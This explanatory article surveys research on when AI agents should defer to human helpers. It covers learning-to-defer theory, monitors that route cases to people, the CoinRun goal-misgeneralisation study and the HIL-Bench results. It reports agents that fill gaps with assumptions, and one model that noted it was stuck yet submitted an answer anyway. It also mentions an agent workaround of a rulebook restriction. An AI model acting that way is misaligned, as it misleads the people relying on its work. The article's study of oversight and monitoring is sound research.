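### Other agents that ask less over time

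Kosoy had earlier proved a guarantee for problems with a finite number of states. The agent has a finite list of hypotheses about how the world works and how the helper behaves. The main assumption is that the helper never enters a trap and has at least a small chance of taking the best action in any state.

At regular intervals, the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks whether the helper might take that action under every hypothesis it still considers possible, and defers to the helper if not. The number of requests is limited because each answer helps the agent learn which hypothesis is true, and there is only so much to learn. The agent can outperform the helper because it learns from the helper which actions are safe and works out for itself which of those is best.

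*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows much more general worlds, in which the next event can depend on everything that has happened so far. The agent assigns a probability to each of many models of the world. It selects the most probable models until they cover, say, 95% of its belief, and follows the policy with the highest worst-case reward across those models. It is more likely to defer to the helper when the helper seems able to earn much more than that worst case. The main assumption is that the agent's models include the true world and the helper's true policy.

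In the long run, this agent does at least as well as the helper, and its chance of deferring to the helper approaches zero. If it is pessimistic enough, it is also very unlikely to be the first to cause any event in a broad class. The agent's models include one that matches the real world until the event happens and then gives zero reward forever. Nothing the agent sees before the event counts against this model, so the agent cannot rule it out and avoids the event. The designers don't have to describe the event in advance, but the full method requires too much computation for all but very simple models.

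Ebtekar and Cohen simplified this approach. Their agent is designed to treat very negative rewards as possible, although they never actually occur. Once it expects high rewards, it has little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new. It defers to a helper when its predicted reward falls below a threshold, and also at random times that become rarer. They show how quickly the agent catches up with the best of several helpers, whereas Cohen and Hutter's results cover only the long run.

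An agent can also learn to imitate the helper without rewards. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), the agent compares several plausible models of the helper. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the models assigns to it, and asks for help with the remaining probability. For example, if one model gives the helper a 90% chance of approving and a 10% chance of holding, and another gives 80% and 20%, the agent approves with probability 0.8, holds with probability 0.1 and asks with probability 0.1. As the models come to agree, the agent asks less often.

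### What the helper's choice can depend on

In all six papers, the helper chooses on the basis of information that the agent also has.

| Work | The helper's choice depends on | Another main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues (2024) | The current observation | Answers carry over to similar observations |
| Plaut and colleagues (2025) | The current state, which the agent sees | Answers carry over to similar states |
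| Kosoy | The current state, which the agent sees, and chance | The helper avoids traps |
| Cohen and Hutter | The shared history and chance | The agent's models include the true world and helper |
| Cohen and colleagues | The shared history and chance | The agent's models include the true helper |
| Ebtekar and Cohen | The shared history and chance | The agent's models include the true world |

The pharmacist doesn't fit this description, because after calling the clinic, the pharmacist may approve one patient's refill and hold another's even though their records are identical. A rule that picks a single action based only on the record would have to treat both patients the same way.

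Local generalization fails as well. The distance between the two records is zero, so the right-hand side of the inequality is zero for any L. The helper's answer for one patient would have to be exactly as safe for the other. But if the agent approves an at-risk patient's refill because the pharmacist approved a stable patient's, it adds a 1% risk of death.

A better description of the observation would not help, because nothing in the pharmacy record distinguishes stable from at-risk patients. By contrast, Plaut and colleagues (2025) discuss spots on an X-ray, where the risk of cancer might jump once a spot is wider than 3 mm. A good description would then treat 3 mm and 3.1 mm spots as very different, and the agent can make that distinction because the X-ray shows the width. The paper lists "total observability" among its limiting assumptions.

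### What would go wrong with the refill agent

None of these papers works through a case like the refill agent's. The rest of this section is an inference from their assumptions.

Under the 2024 algorithm, the agent would ask about the first ambiguous record because it had nothing to compare it with. The pharmacist would probably say "approve", as they do for 86% of these patients. The second patient's record would then be at distance zero from a stored record with the answer "approve", so the agent would approve without asking if the chosen candidate also proposed approving. By the hundredth patient, the candidates that approve this record would have most of the weight, since the pharmacist usually agrees with them. The agent would ask only in its occasional random checks, and about one in ten of its own approvals would go to at-risk patients. Neither the distance check nor Liaw and Plaut's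 trusted region can prevent these mistakes, because the record is familiar.

The methods that allow for chance in the helper's choices have a different problem. Cohen and colleagues illustrate theirs with a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three demanding clients. The clients like variety, so the travel agent varies the recommendations, and an imitator only has to learn how often to recommend each kind. The imitator asked for help about 490 times in 32,768 steps, averaged over 20 runs, and no client ever left.

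The pharmacist's answers also look random to an agent that sees only the record, with 86% approvals and 14% holds. This is another case of the imitation gap, but here the imitator also stops asking once it has learned these percentages. It would then approve 86% of patients at random, and its average penalty would be 0.86 × 20 + 0.14 × 9, or about 18.5. The pharmacist's average penalty is 1.45 before the asking fee.

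Cohen and Hutter's agent could make the same mistake when it decides whether to defer, because it estimates the helper's performance by treating the helper's choices as random given the shared history. Even given the true penalties, it would estimate a penalty of 18.5 for deferring to the pharmacist and 9 for holding every refill, so it would have little reason to ask.

Its protection against unprecedented events would not help either, because it covers only events that the agent can identify from its own history. "Approving a refill with this record" is such an event, but it is not unprecedented, since the pharmacist has done it many times for stable patients. "Approving a refill for an at-risk patient" is not covered, because the agent's history looks the same for at-risk and stable patients when it acts. Similarly, Ebtekar and Cohen's agent becomes cautious in new situations, but this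 one is routine.

### Why the need for help can be permanent

Asking the pharmacist is still the best option for the hundredth ambiguous record, because the earlier answers are about other patients' kidney function and don't make this record any less ambiguous. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* divides expected regret into a shortfall from the best available policy and the unavoidable loss. Past answers can reduce the shortfall but not the unavoidable loss.

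Kosoy's limit on the number of requests assumes a fixed amount to learn. The refill agent has some fixed facts to learn, such as the share of at-risk patients and the pharmacist's error rate, but every new patient also brings a new unknown, so the total keeps growing.

If 30% of all requests come with the ambiguous record and the agent masters the rest, its query rate can fall to 30%. Lowering it further would make the agent's decisions worse. To match the pharmacist's safety, the agent must keep its query rate high for requests with the ambiguous record. With the death rates above, it can decide only about 28 of 1,000 such requests itself if it is to keep its regret over them below one percentage point.

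A pharmacist who had only the pharmacy record and held every refill could meet the theorems' assumptions about the helper. The agent could then eventually stop asking without losing anything.

The agent may also need to ask less often when a patient returns. If it remembers that the clinic found healthy kidneys last month, its observation differs from the one it would have for a new patient, so it may not have to ask again until that result is out of date.

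## Monitors that route cases to a person

The agents in the last section decide when to ask while they are learning their task. Many developers instead have a finished agent whose policy they can't or don't want to change. They can add a monitor, a separate rule that checks each step and either lets the agent act or hands the decision to a helper.

For the refill agent, the monitor could be a single instruction to send every request with the ambiguous record to the pharmacist. This lowers the average penalty on those requests from 9 to 3.45 without changing the agent's own policy. The monitor only has to recognise the kind of record on which the agent goes wrong, which is much easier than telling at-risk patients from stable ones.

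Usually nobody has a list of those records. The tests for missing information can find some of them in advance, and otherwise the monitor has to rely on a signal that an error is likely. (Developers also build monitors to catch deliberate misconduct. That is a harder job, because an agent that merely lacks a fact or a skill isn't trying to get past its monitor.)

### What different signals make of the ambiguous record

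| Signal | The monitor asks when | On the ambiguous record |
|---|---|---|
| Action uncertainty | The policy spreads its probability over several actions | Depends on how developers trained the policy |
| Unusual observation | The observation is unlike the training data | Never asks, because the record is common |
| Learned router | Past cases suggest the helper would do better | Asks, given enough past cases with known outcomes |
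| Prediction set | More than one action passes a calibrated threshold | Depends on the success rate the developers request |

Action uncertainty takes almost no extra computation to measure, because the policy already gives each action a probability. A monitor can send a case to a person when the highest probability is low, when the top two are close, or when the entropy is high, meaning that the probabilities are spread out. But these measures describe the policy, not the patient, so a monitor can treat two refill agents differently even when both lack the same fact. An agent trained on the true penalties holds every ambiguous request with complete confidence, so the monitor would never send one to the pharmacist. An agent trained to copy the doctors' labels approves these requests with 90% confidence, so a monitor that refers cases below 95% would send them all.

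A learned router is a model trained on past cases to predict whether the helper would do better than the agent. Training one amounts to learning to defer with the agent's policy held fixed, so it requires cases where someone knows the right decision.

Monitors that flag unusual observations can raise alarms in unfamiliar situations that the agent can handle. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, tested several monitors on a pair of robots that close a box. When the boxes were unfamiliar sizes, the robots still succeeded 41% of the time. Three monitors that compared observations with those from earlier successful runs raised an alarm in all of these successes.

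Agia's alternative checks whether the robot's consecutive plans agree. The policy plans several actions ahead but carries out only the first few before planning again, so the plans overlap. The monitor measures how much the overlapping parts differ and adds this up over the run. It raises an alarm when the total exceeds the totals from 95% of earlier successful runs. With the unfamiliar boxes, it caught 99% of failures and wrongly flagged 7% of successes.

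It did much worse when the robots failed steadily, for instance by stalling or drifting off course, and caught only 44% of those failures. A refill agent that holds every request would look steady too. Agia added a second monitor, a vision-language model that watches a video of the run and judges whether the robot is making progress. Together, the two monitors caught 93%. In a test with a real robot pushing a chair, they caught all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successes.

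### KnowNo

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, built a monitor called KnowNo for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. Told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there are two bowls on the counter, a robot might pick the metal one and start a fire. KnowNo uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's confidence scores into a set of answers with a guaranteed chance of including the right one. It works like this:

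1. The developers collect past cases, 400 in the paper. For each, a language model proposes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". A person marks the correct option.
2. For each case, they record the confidence that the model gave to the correct option.
3. They choose a success rate, say 85%, and sort the 400 recorded confidences from highest to lowest. The threshold is the 341st, because 85% of 401 is 340.85, which rounds up to 341.
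4. In a new case, the monitor keeps every option whose confidence is at least the threshold.
5. If exactly one option is left, the robot carries it out. If there are more, it asks a person to choose among them, and the person stops the robot if none is right.

Suppose the threshold is 0.2, and the model gives 0.5 to the plastic bowl, 0.3 to the metal bowl and less than 0.2 to each other option. Both bowls stay in the set, so the robot asks for help.

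In symbols, with C(x) for the set of options kept in case x, y for the correct option and ε for the error rate the developers accept, the guarantee is

P(y is in C(x)) ≥ 1 − ε

The proof relies on the new case coming from the same source as the 400 old ones. The confidence in its correct option is then equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the ranking. The correct option passes the threshold if its confidence is among the top 341, and the chance of that is 341/401, or just over 85%.

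This argument does not require the model's confidences to be accurate. If the model is poor, the threshold drops, the sets grow and the robot asks more often. Ren and colleagues also tightened ε slightly so that the guarantee holds for 99% of the calibration samples they might have drawn, rather than only on average.

In tasks with several steps, what the robot does first affects what it sees next, so Ren and colleagues gave each past task a single score, the lowest confidence the model assigned to any correct step. If that lowest value passes the threshold, so do all the others, and the guarantee covers the whole task.

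### What the guarantee leaves out

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, points out two limits of the guarantee. It assumes that new cases resemble the calibration cases, and it is marginal, meaning it holds on average over all cases but may fail for any particular kind.

The refill agent shows how a guarantee that holds only on average can go wrong. Suppose the developers calibrate on 400 ambiguous requests, 360 of them for stable patients, and the model always gives "approve" a confidence of 0.9 and "hold" 0.1. With an 85% target, the threshold is the 341st-highest confidence in the correct action, which is 0.9. Only "approve" passes, so the agent approves every request without asking. It is right 90% of the time, which satisfies the guarantee, and its average penalty is 20. With a 95% target, the threshold is the 381st-highest confidence, which is 0.1, so both actions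 pass and every request goes to the pharmacist.

Correct decisions on other records can hide errors on ambiguous requests. If ambiguous requests make up 30% of the total and the agent is confident and correct on the rest, approving every ambiguous request would produce wrong approvals for only 3% of all requests, which a 95% target would allow. To prevent this, the developers would need a target above 97% or a separate calibration for this record.

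Ren and colleagues also require that the text given to the model describe the relevant objects, that the robot be able to carry out the chosen step, and that the person answer correctly. They tested KnowNo on two real robots, one sorting toy food on a table and one working in an office kitchen. They compared it with Simple Set, which adds options in order of confidence until their combined confidence reaches a threshold. They set that threshold so that both methods would choose correct plans equally often.

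| Robot and method | Correct plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table, KnowNo (target 75%) | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps, 92% of trials |
| Table, Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps, 100% of trials |
| Table, never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo (target 85%) | 87% | 76% | 67% of trials |
| Kitchen, Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of trials |
| Kitchen, never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

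In the kitchen, the plans met the target, but the rate of completed tasks fell nine points short because the robot sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan. The help rates are also high, partly because the tests used deliberately ambiguous instructions. These rates are therefore a poor guide to how often a robot would ask for help in an ordinary kitchen. With GPT-3.5, a weaker language model, KnowNo still chose correct plans 87% of the time but needed help in 86% of kitchen cases.

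Later work tries to reduce how often the robot asks for help. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) traces excessive requests to poor confidence scores, which conformal prediction can compensate for only by producing large sets. Its method has a vision-language model list what the person might have meant, with a probability for each meaning. It then rates how well each possible action fits each meaning and combines these ratings with the probabilities, which lowered the help rate. *CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes the robot's language model to need less help, then applies conformal prediction as before. This can remove requests that come from a badly trained model, but when an instruction fits two bowls, narrowing the set to one would mean guessing.

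Changes in surroundings are harder to deal with. *INSIGHT* (2025) compares conformal monitors with a model trained to predict when a robot needs help. Some of its tests place objects in new positions or use objects the robot had never handled. The conformal guarantee formally holds only in the tests without these changes.

### The monitor that missed the coin

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) studies an agent whose surroundings change after training. The experiment uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. The coin was always at the far right during training, so the agent learned to run right rather than look for the coin. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent jumped over it and kept going. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent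 pursues a goal that matched the real one only during training.

The helper was a second agent, trained on levels with the coin in random places. Reaching the coin earned 10 points and anything else earned nothing. Trinh and colleagues did not penalize the agent for asking. They measured the share of steps on which it asked for help and compared methods at equal shares, using 1,000 random levels for each experiment.

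The first five monitors each used a different measure of action uncertainty, such as the highest probability or the entropy. Each requested help when its measure was extreme compared with its values on the training levels. All five did better than no help, even when they requested it rarely, and none was significantly better than the others.

But the agent seldom asked for help when it reached the coin in the middle of the level. It usually asked after running past the coin to the far right wall, where the coin should have been. Running right had always worked, so the policy had no reason to be uncertain on the way.

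Next they tried to detect unusual observations with Deep SVDD, a neural network that learns to map ordinary inputs close to a central point and flags inputs that land far from it. The version that received the raw image barely beat the action-based monitors. The version that received the agent's features, which are the outputs of its network's second-to-last layer, did clearly better.

Trinh and colleagues then added a baseline that asks for help at random, with the same probability at every step. It significantly outperformed all the action-based monitors and roughly matched the monitors for unusual observations. They suspect that random requests do well because many come early, when the helper can still steer the character to the coin.

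Two routers trained directly on the test levels show how much better a monitor could be. Both did far better than every other method, and they also beat the helper playing alone. Such routers aren't practical, because developers rarely have the test conditions in advance.

| Input to the router | Asks when the coin is in view | Asks when it is not |
|---|---|---|
| The raw image | 11.4% of steps | 0% of steps |
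| The agent's features | 6.1% of steps | 13.4% of steps |

The router given the raw image learned to ask for help when the coin appeared. The router given the agent's features learned to ask near ledges, a good substitute because coins in these levels often sit on them. Training would have rewarded this second router for using the coin's position if the features had contained it, so Trinh and colleagues conclude that the features don't represent the coin at all. The evidence is indirect, since it comes from what one router learned, but the conclusion also explains why none of the earlier monitors reacted to the coin. The agent's training had kept only information that mattered for reward, and the coin's position didn't matter because it never varied.

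Aliasing limits a monitor as well as the agent, because the monitor can't distinguish situations that look the same in its own observations. A monitor that reads only the agent's features can't detect anything those features leave out. The coin was visible in the image, so the agent lacked training rather than information, but the monitor lacked information because the coin's position was missing from the features it read.

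The refill agent could have this problem at the clinic where at-risk patients' records list a kidney drug that the agent overlooks. If the agent's features leave out the drug, a monitor that reads only those features cannot identify these patients, but one that reads the records could.

### Nineteen environments and no winner

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) went well beyond the single game CoinRun, comparing 23 methods in 19 environments: three simple grid mazes, eleven video games and five robot tasks. The monitor could also take control back from the helper at any step. Each step by the helper incurred a penalty, set as a fraction of the average reward per step, and each method's score combined its results over penalties from zero to the full average.

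Developers often have to tune a monitor without access to the helper or the new conditions. Danesh and colleagues simulated both using the training tasks. They trained a deliberately weak agent on only a few of the tasks, used the real agent as its helper, and chose the monitor's settings by how well the pair did on the full set. Methods tuned this way came first in 14 of the 19 environments.

No method came first in more than three of the 19 environments. Asking at random, with a probability chosen in rehearsal, beat more elaborate methods in several of them. The ranking of signals from the CoinRun study didn't carry over, because measures of action uncertainty significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 environments. A developer can't pick a signal from these results and expect it to work elsewhere. Any proposed monitor should at least beat asking at random.

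Danesh and colleagues also tested what limited the methods. Tuning the monitors on the real test conditions instead of the rehearsal made little difference in most environments, but replacing them with a router trained on the test conditions brought large gains in 10 of the 19. So the main weakness was the kind of rule the monitors used, usually one threshold on one number. In 15 of the 19 environments, trained routers that received the raw observation did better than those that received only the agent's features or action probabilities, which supports the lesson from CoinRun.

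All the helpers in these tests were programs. People get tired, take time to understand a situation, and make mistakes. The fixed penalty for asking for help doesn't account for this.

### Handing over during a task

A threshold that works for a whole task can fail when the monitor applies it at every step. In *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to estimate the probability that an agent would succeed at a simulated household task, updated at each point in the task. The estimates worked well for identifying tasks that the agent should give up or hand over entirely.

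Min and colleagues then used the same estimate to request help with single steps, but this no longer worked. The helper's step raised the estimate just above the threshold, so the agent took over again. The agent's next steps lowered the estimate, which triggered another request. In one run they describe, the agent kept alternating with the helper in situations where success was unlikely, while an agent that asked for help at random steps finished the task.

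Their solution takes into account what happens after the request. The agent should ask in state s when

r < Δp / ΔM

where r is the price of one request, Δp is how much asking now raises the probability of success, and ΔM is how much it raises the expected total number of requests. A step that leads straight to another request has a larger ΔM, so the rule is less likely to choose it. The developers adjust r until the average number of requests fits their budget and then train a monitor to follow the resulting decisions. In the paper's tests, about one request per task did roughly as well as a system that used the helper at every step, around eight times per task. The helpers were stronger models and extra computation, not people.

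Language models raise the same question within a single answer. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, considers a small model that can hand a problem to a larger one before it has finished writing. Let b be the current estimate that the small model's answer will be right, q the probability that the larger model would be right, L the penalty for a wrong answer, γ the asking fee, and κ the cost of each remaining step, with T − t steps to go. Handing over costs γ + (1 − q)L on average, and finishing alone costs (T − t)κ + (1 − b)L. Handing over is therefore cheaper when

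b < q − γ/L + (T − t)κ/L

With q = 0.9, γ = 0.15 and L = 1, the threshold at the end of the answer is 75%. Applied earlier, this rule hands problems over too readily, because it doesn't account for the chance that a few more words will show whether the model is on the right track. In Shaikh's simulation, it handed over 68% of problems and reached 93.4% accuracy. The best rule, which accounts for that chance, handed over 40% and reached 96.0%.

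Shaikh tested a simpler rule, with one constant threshold, on 257 programming problems, using a small model with 1.5 billion parameters and a larger one with 7 billion.

| Method | Problems solved | Text generated, relative to the small model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 62.3% | 1.00 |
| Finish the answer, then decide | 75.0% | 1.41 |
| Decide while writing | 74.7% | 0.98 |

Deciding whether to hand over a problem while the answer is still being written saves the effort of finishing answers that are going wrong. In one test, 37% of the problems were handed over, on average 29% of the way through the answer. The test covered only one pair of models and one set of problems, so the size of the saving may not carry over.

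The danger is a wrong answer that looks confident. In the simulation, Shaikh made 30% of the failures look like successes. Accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the share of problems the monitor handed over to a person fell from 47% to 37%. A drop in requests for help can therefore reflect a worse monitor rather than a better agent.

The larger model solved 54 of the 97 problems that the small model got wrong, which shows that it had more skill. But both models read the same problems, so the larger one could not supply a fact missing from them.

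### Whether acting on an alarm helps

An accurate alarm can be useless if it comes too late or if the response does more harm than good. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) tested this with two robot policies in simulation. They saved the simulator's complete state throughout 1,562 runs, 262 of which failed, so they could return to any saved moment and try different responses. They did this 128,340 times.

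The number of failures that could still be saved depended on how the robot responded. In one set of 66 failures, only 14 included a moment when the robot had an estimated chance of success of at least 50% if it continued. The number rose to 34 when the robot could also use a scripted recovery, in which it pauses, releases its grip and pulls back. With a robot deliberately made less precise, the same script reduced the number of failures that could be saved.

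They also worked out when it pays to stop the robot and start again. A reset costs 1, and running time costs 0.1 for a typical successful run. One monitor raised an alarm when the robot's arm had not moved noticeably for some time. In 1,000 runs with the first policy, the sums are roughly as follows:

- About 137 runs would fail. The monitor catches 88% of them, or about 121, and stops each one 87 steps early on average. Each early stop saves about 0.09, for a total of about 10.8.
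- Each false alarm throws away a run that would have succeeded and costs about 1.24, for the reset and the new attempt.
- The savings therefore cover about nine false alarms among the 863 successful runs, or 1% of them.

The monitor raised false alarms in 7.25% of successful runs (about 63). Acting on its alarms raised the expected cost of a completed task by about 28% compared with ignoring them. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would lower that cost only if it raised false alarms in less than about 3% of successful runs.

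Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues compared 15 combinations of monitor and test condition. The monitors counted as useful in 61 of 75 assessments based on five standard measures of accuracy and timing, but none of the 15 combinations passed a test of whether acting on the alarms lowered the expected cost. The assessments overlap, so the counts are not independent evidence, but the contrast is large. One reason for the contrast is that every failed run lasted until the time limit, so a score based only on a run's length could separate failures from successes perfectly.

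Monitors can still be useful despite these results. On the less precise robots, which failed more often, one monitor saved time overall in three of six tests. Using the scripted recovery instead of a full reset cut the extra time by a factor of between 3 and 13. The failures also wasted only time. If they had broken something, stopping them early would have mattered more, and more false alarms would have been acceptable. None of the responses involved a person, whose time would also need to be counted.

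### Do language agents ask?

An agent built on a language model can ask for help through an ordinary tool call, so the model itself often serves as the monitor. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models do this. The benchmark has 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing SQL database queries. People edited the tasks to create 1,131 gaps, of which 42% are missing facts, 36% are ambiguous requests and 22% are contradictions. For example, one task is to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of "quick".

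The agent can get the answers only by asking a simulated colleague, because they aren't in its files or databases. The colleague is a language model that answers questions about the gaps and replies that any other question is irrelevant. To make sure the gaps mattered, the developers kept only tasks that models almost never passed without asking, and that at least one model usually passed when given all the answers. This makes the benchmark a direct test of missing information, unlike AbstentionBench, where the model has nobody to ask.

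The main score, Ask-F1, combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a gap, and recall is the share of gaps that its questions resolve.

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that resolves four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has 80% recall but only 8% precision. Its Ask-F1 is 14.5%, so an agent can't score well by asking about everything.

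The results below count a task as passed if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| Model | Passed with all the facts | Passed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database queries** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
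| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| **Software engineering** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

The models could do most of the tasks and had a colleague who would answer questions, but they failed because they filled the gaps with assumptions. The benchmark is also strict, since an agent has to resolve every gap to pass. An agent with an independent 80% chance of resolving each of four gaps would resolve all four only 41% of the time.

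Agents discover many gaps only while doing the work. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read the task description and ask questions but could not access the database, its recall on the query tasks fell from 61% to 11%. A monitor that checks only the incoming request would miss most of these gaps.

The GPT models mostly acted on wrong beliefs and rarely noticed that anything was missing, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes noted in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted an answer anyway. Training a model to notice gaps might therefore do little for one that already notices them but still submits an answer.

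The paper's leaderboard adds several newer models. GPT-5.5 passed 32% of the software tasks and 27% of the query tasks, compared with 1% and 17% for GPT-5.4. Much of the gain probably came from better asking, since its recall over both kinds of task was 53%, compared with 25% for GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.7 improved on Opus 4.6 in software, from 9% to 15%, but stayed at 39% on queries. Kimi K2.6 had the highest share of questions on target, at 62%, but resolved only 29% of the gaps. Labs have released stronger models since then, and the gap may now be smaller.

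### Training a model to ask

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, to ask better questions. They trained it on 120 tasks of one kind and tested it on 30 others. Each question that targeted a gap added 0.3 to the model's reward, and each irrelevant or repeated question subtracted 0.1. The share of gaps the model had uncovered was added at the end of the task.

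Training improved both precision and recall, and the model passed more tasks. A model trained only on database queries also got better at asking in software tasks, and vice versa. So the model seems to have learned something more general than which database terms are usually vague.

Training made the model better at asking, but the model still needed the colleague to tell it how quick a pit stop has to be.

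The rewards also affect how readily the model asks. Without the bonus at the end, a question raises the expected reward if it has more than a 25% chance of finding a gap, because 0.25 × 0.3 equals 0.75 × 0.1. The bonus lowers that threshold. This suits the experiment's tasks, but they all had at least three gaps, so the results don't show how often the trained model would interrupt someone when nothing was missing.

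## When routing to a person beats updating the policy

The experiment that trained a model to ask put a price on every question. Developers choosing between a helper and a policy update can do the same with the real costs. The agent should ask when

asking fee + expected cost of the helper's errors < expected cost of the best alternative

The agent's only alternatives to asking the helper are to abstain or to act on its best guess, with or without updating its policy first.

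### Break-even points

As before, asking costs 2 + 29e on the ambiguous record, which comes to 3.45 for the pharmacist. The table lists the break-even error rates alongside the highest fee worth paying.

| Alternative to asking | Its cost | Asking is better if the helper errs less than | Highest fee worth paying the pharmacist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the request undecided | 4 | 6.9% | 2.55 |
| Hold (the best policy that decides alone) | 9 | 24% | 7.55 |
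| Approve (the policy retrained on the commonest label) | 20 | 62% | 18.55 |

The fair comparison for a helper is with the best policy the agent could have, which holds these requests. In the last row, even a helper who is wrong 60% of the time seems worth asking, but only because the alternative is a badly retrained policy.

*Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* also gives a lower bound of 9, so no update brings the loss from deciding alone below the loss from asking this pharmacist. Abstaining comes much closer, with a gap of 0.55.

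Whether an agent should ask for help depends on how much the helper would change the outcome, which the agent's risk of failure doesn't measure. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Calibration Is Not Control*, using ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks. They replayed runs up to a chosen point and then tried three continuations: letting the agent carry on, handing over to an expert, and quitting. Where the estimated risk of failure was above 70%, handing over was best 46% of the time and quitting 48%. A monitor based only on risk would have treated both kinds of case alike.

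When the same monitor was trained to predict how well handing over would turn out, instead of whether the agent would fail, its average shortfall from the best choice fell from 0.51 to 0.09. In a live test on 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 as the helper, a controller trained on the results of handing over handed over in 35% of tasks and succeeded in 45%. A controller that reacted to risk handed over more often (48%) but succeeded less often (37%). The agents were small models, and the gains were small on two sets of reasoning problems, where the helper was the same model checking its own answer.

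### When the monitor makes mistakes

So far we have assumed that every ambiguous request reaches the pharmacist and no others do. Suppose instead that a monitor catches 90% of ambiguous requests and needlessly sends the pharmacist 2% of clear ones, and that 50 of every 1,000 requests are ambiguous.

| Requests | Number | Cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous, sent to the pharmacist | 45 | 3.45 | 155 |
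| Ambiguous, missed by the monitor and held | 5 | 9 | 45 |
| Clear, sent needlessly | 19 | 2 | 38 |
| Clear, decided by the agent | 931 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | | 238 |

The best policy alone would hold all 50 ambiguous requests, which would cost 450. Abstaining on every request the monitor flags would cost 301, and sending every request to the pharmacist would cost about 2,070.

These totals are based on the assumptions that the agent is always right on clear requests, the monitor costs nothing to run, and the pharmacist never errs on the 19 clear requests. If the pharmacist's errors on those requests were as frequent and as costly as on the ambiguous ones, the total would rise to about 266. The most doubtful assumption is that the pharmacist stays equally accurate and available however many requests arrive.

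Each correct alarm gains 5.55 compared with holding, and each false one loses 2. Routing therefore beats holding as long as more than about 26% of the alarms are correct. Here 45 of 64 alarms (70%) are correct. The false-alarm rate could rise from 2% to 13% before routing lost its advantage.

Routing is harder to justify when ambiguous requests are rare. If only 1 request in 1,000 were ambiguous, the same monitor would send a person about 20 clear requests for every ambiguous one, and routing would not be worthwhile. It becomes worthwhile at about 8 in 1,000. Computer security analysts face the same problem because genuine attacks are rare among the events they screen. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) calls this base-rate problem a primary driver of alert fatigue, even with highly accurate detectors.

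### Changing the observation instead of the parameters

The developers could also connect the pharmacy record to the clinics' laboratory results. Suppose this work is equivalent to a one-time penalty of 100,000 and removes the ambiguity completely. It would then save 238 per 1,000 requests compared with routing and break even after about 420,000 requests. Compared with the best policy alone, it would break even after about 222,000.

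This option may also require a training run, since the agent has to learn what the new results mean. But that run can reduce the loss on an ambiguous request from 9 to 0, whereas further training on the old record is never worthwhile for an agent that already holds these requests.

The payback point is sensitive to running costs. If the laboratory connection costs 0.10 per request to maintain, the developers need about 723,000 requests to recover their money, and if it costs more than 0.238, they never recover it. Partial coverage matters less. If the connection reaches the laboratories for only 80% of the ambiguous patients, the payback point moves only to about 491,000 requests. The other patients have an empty field where the result should be, which a monitor can detect without error, and the pharmacist can still phone their clinics.

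Sometimes a situation is ambiguous because a rule is missing, and adding it takes only a sentence. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) examines τ³, a benchmark in which agents handle reservations under a written rulebook. The rulebook had a clause that didn't make clear whether an agent could combine permitted steps to get around a restriction. One task counted such a workaround as correct and another as wrong. The maintainers adjusted the instructions for individual tasks but left the clause alone. The paper recommends clarifying the rulebook, because one sentence there covers every present and future task. Training an agent on both verdicts would leave the clause unclear.

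Routing can show developers what to add. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for shared work between people and agents, requires an agent that abstains to give a category of reason, such as insufficient evidence. Frequent abstentions may point to missing tools, incomplete knowledge bases or unclear rules. If the pharmacist phones about kidney function in every routed case, the developers know the record needs a field for it. They can start routing now and decide about the 100,000 once they know how many requests are ambiguous.

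### The case for updating

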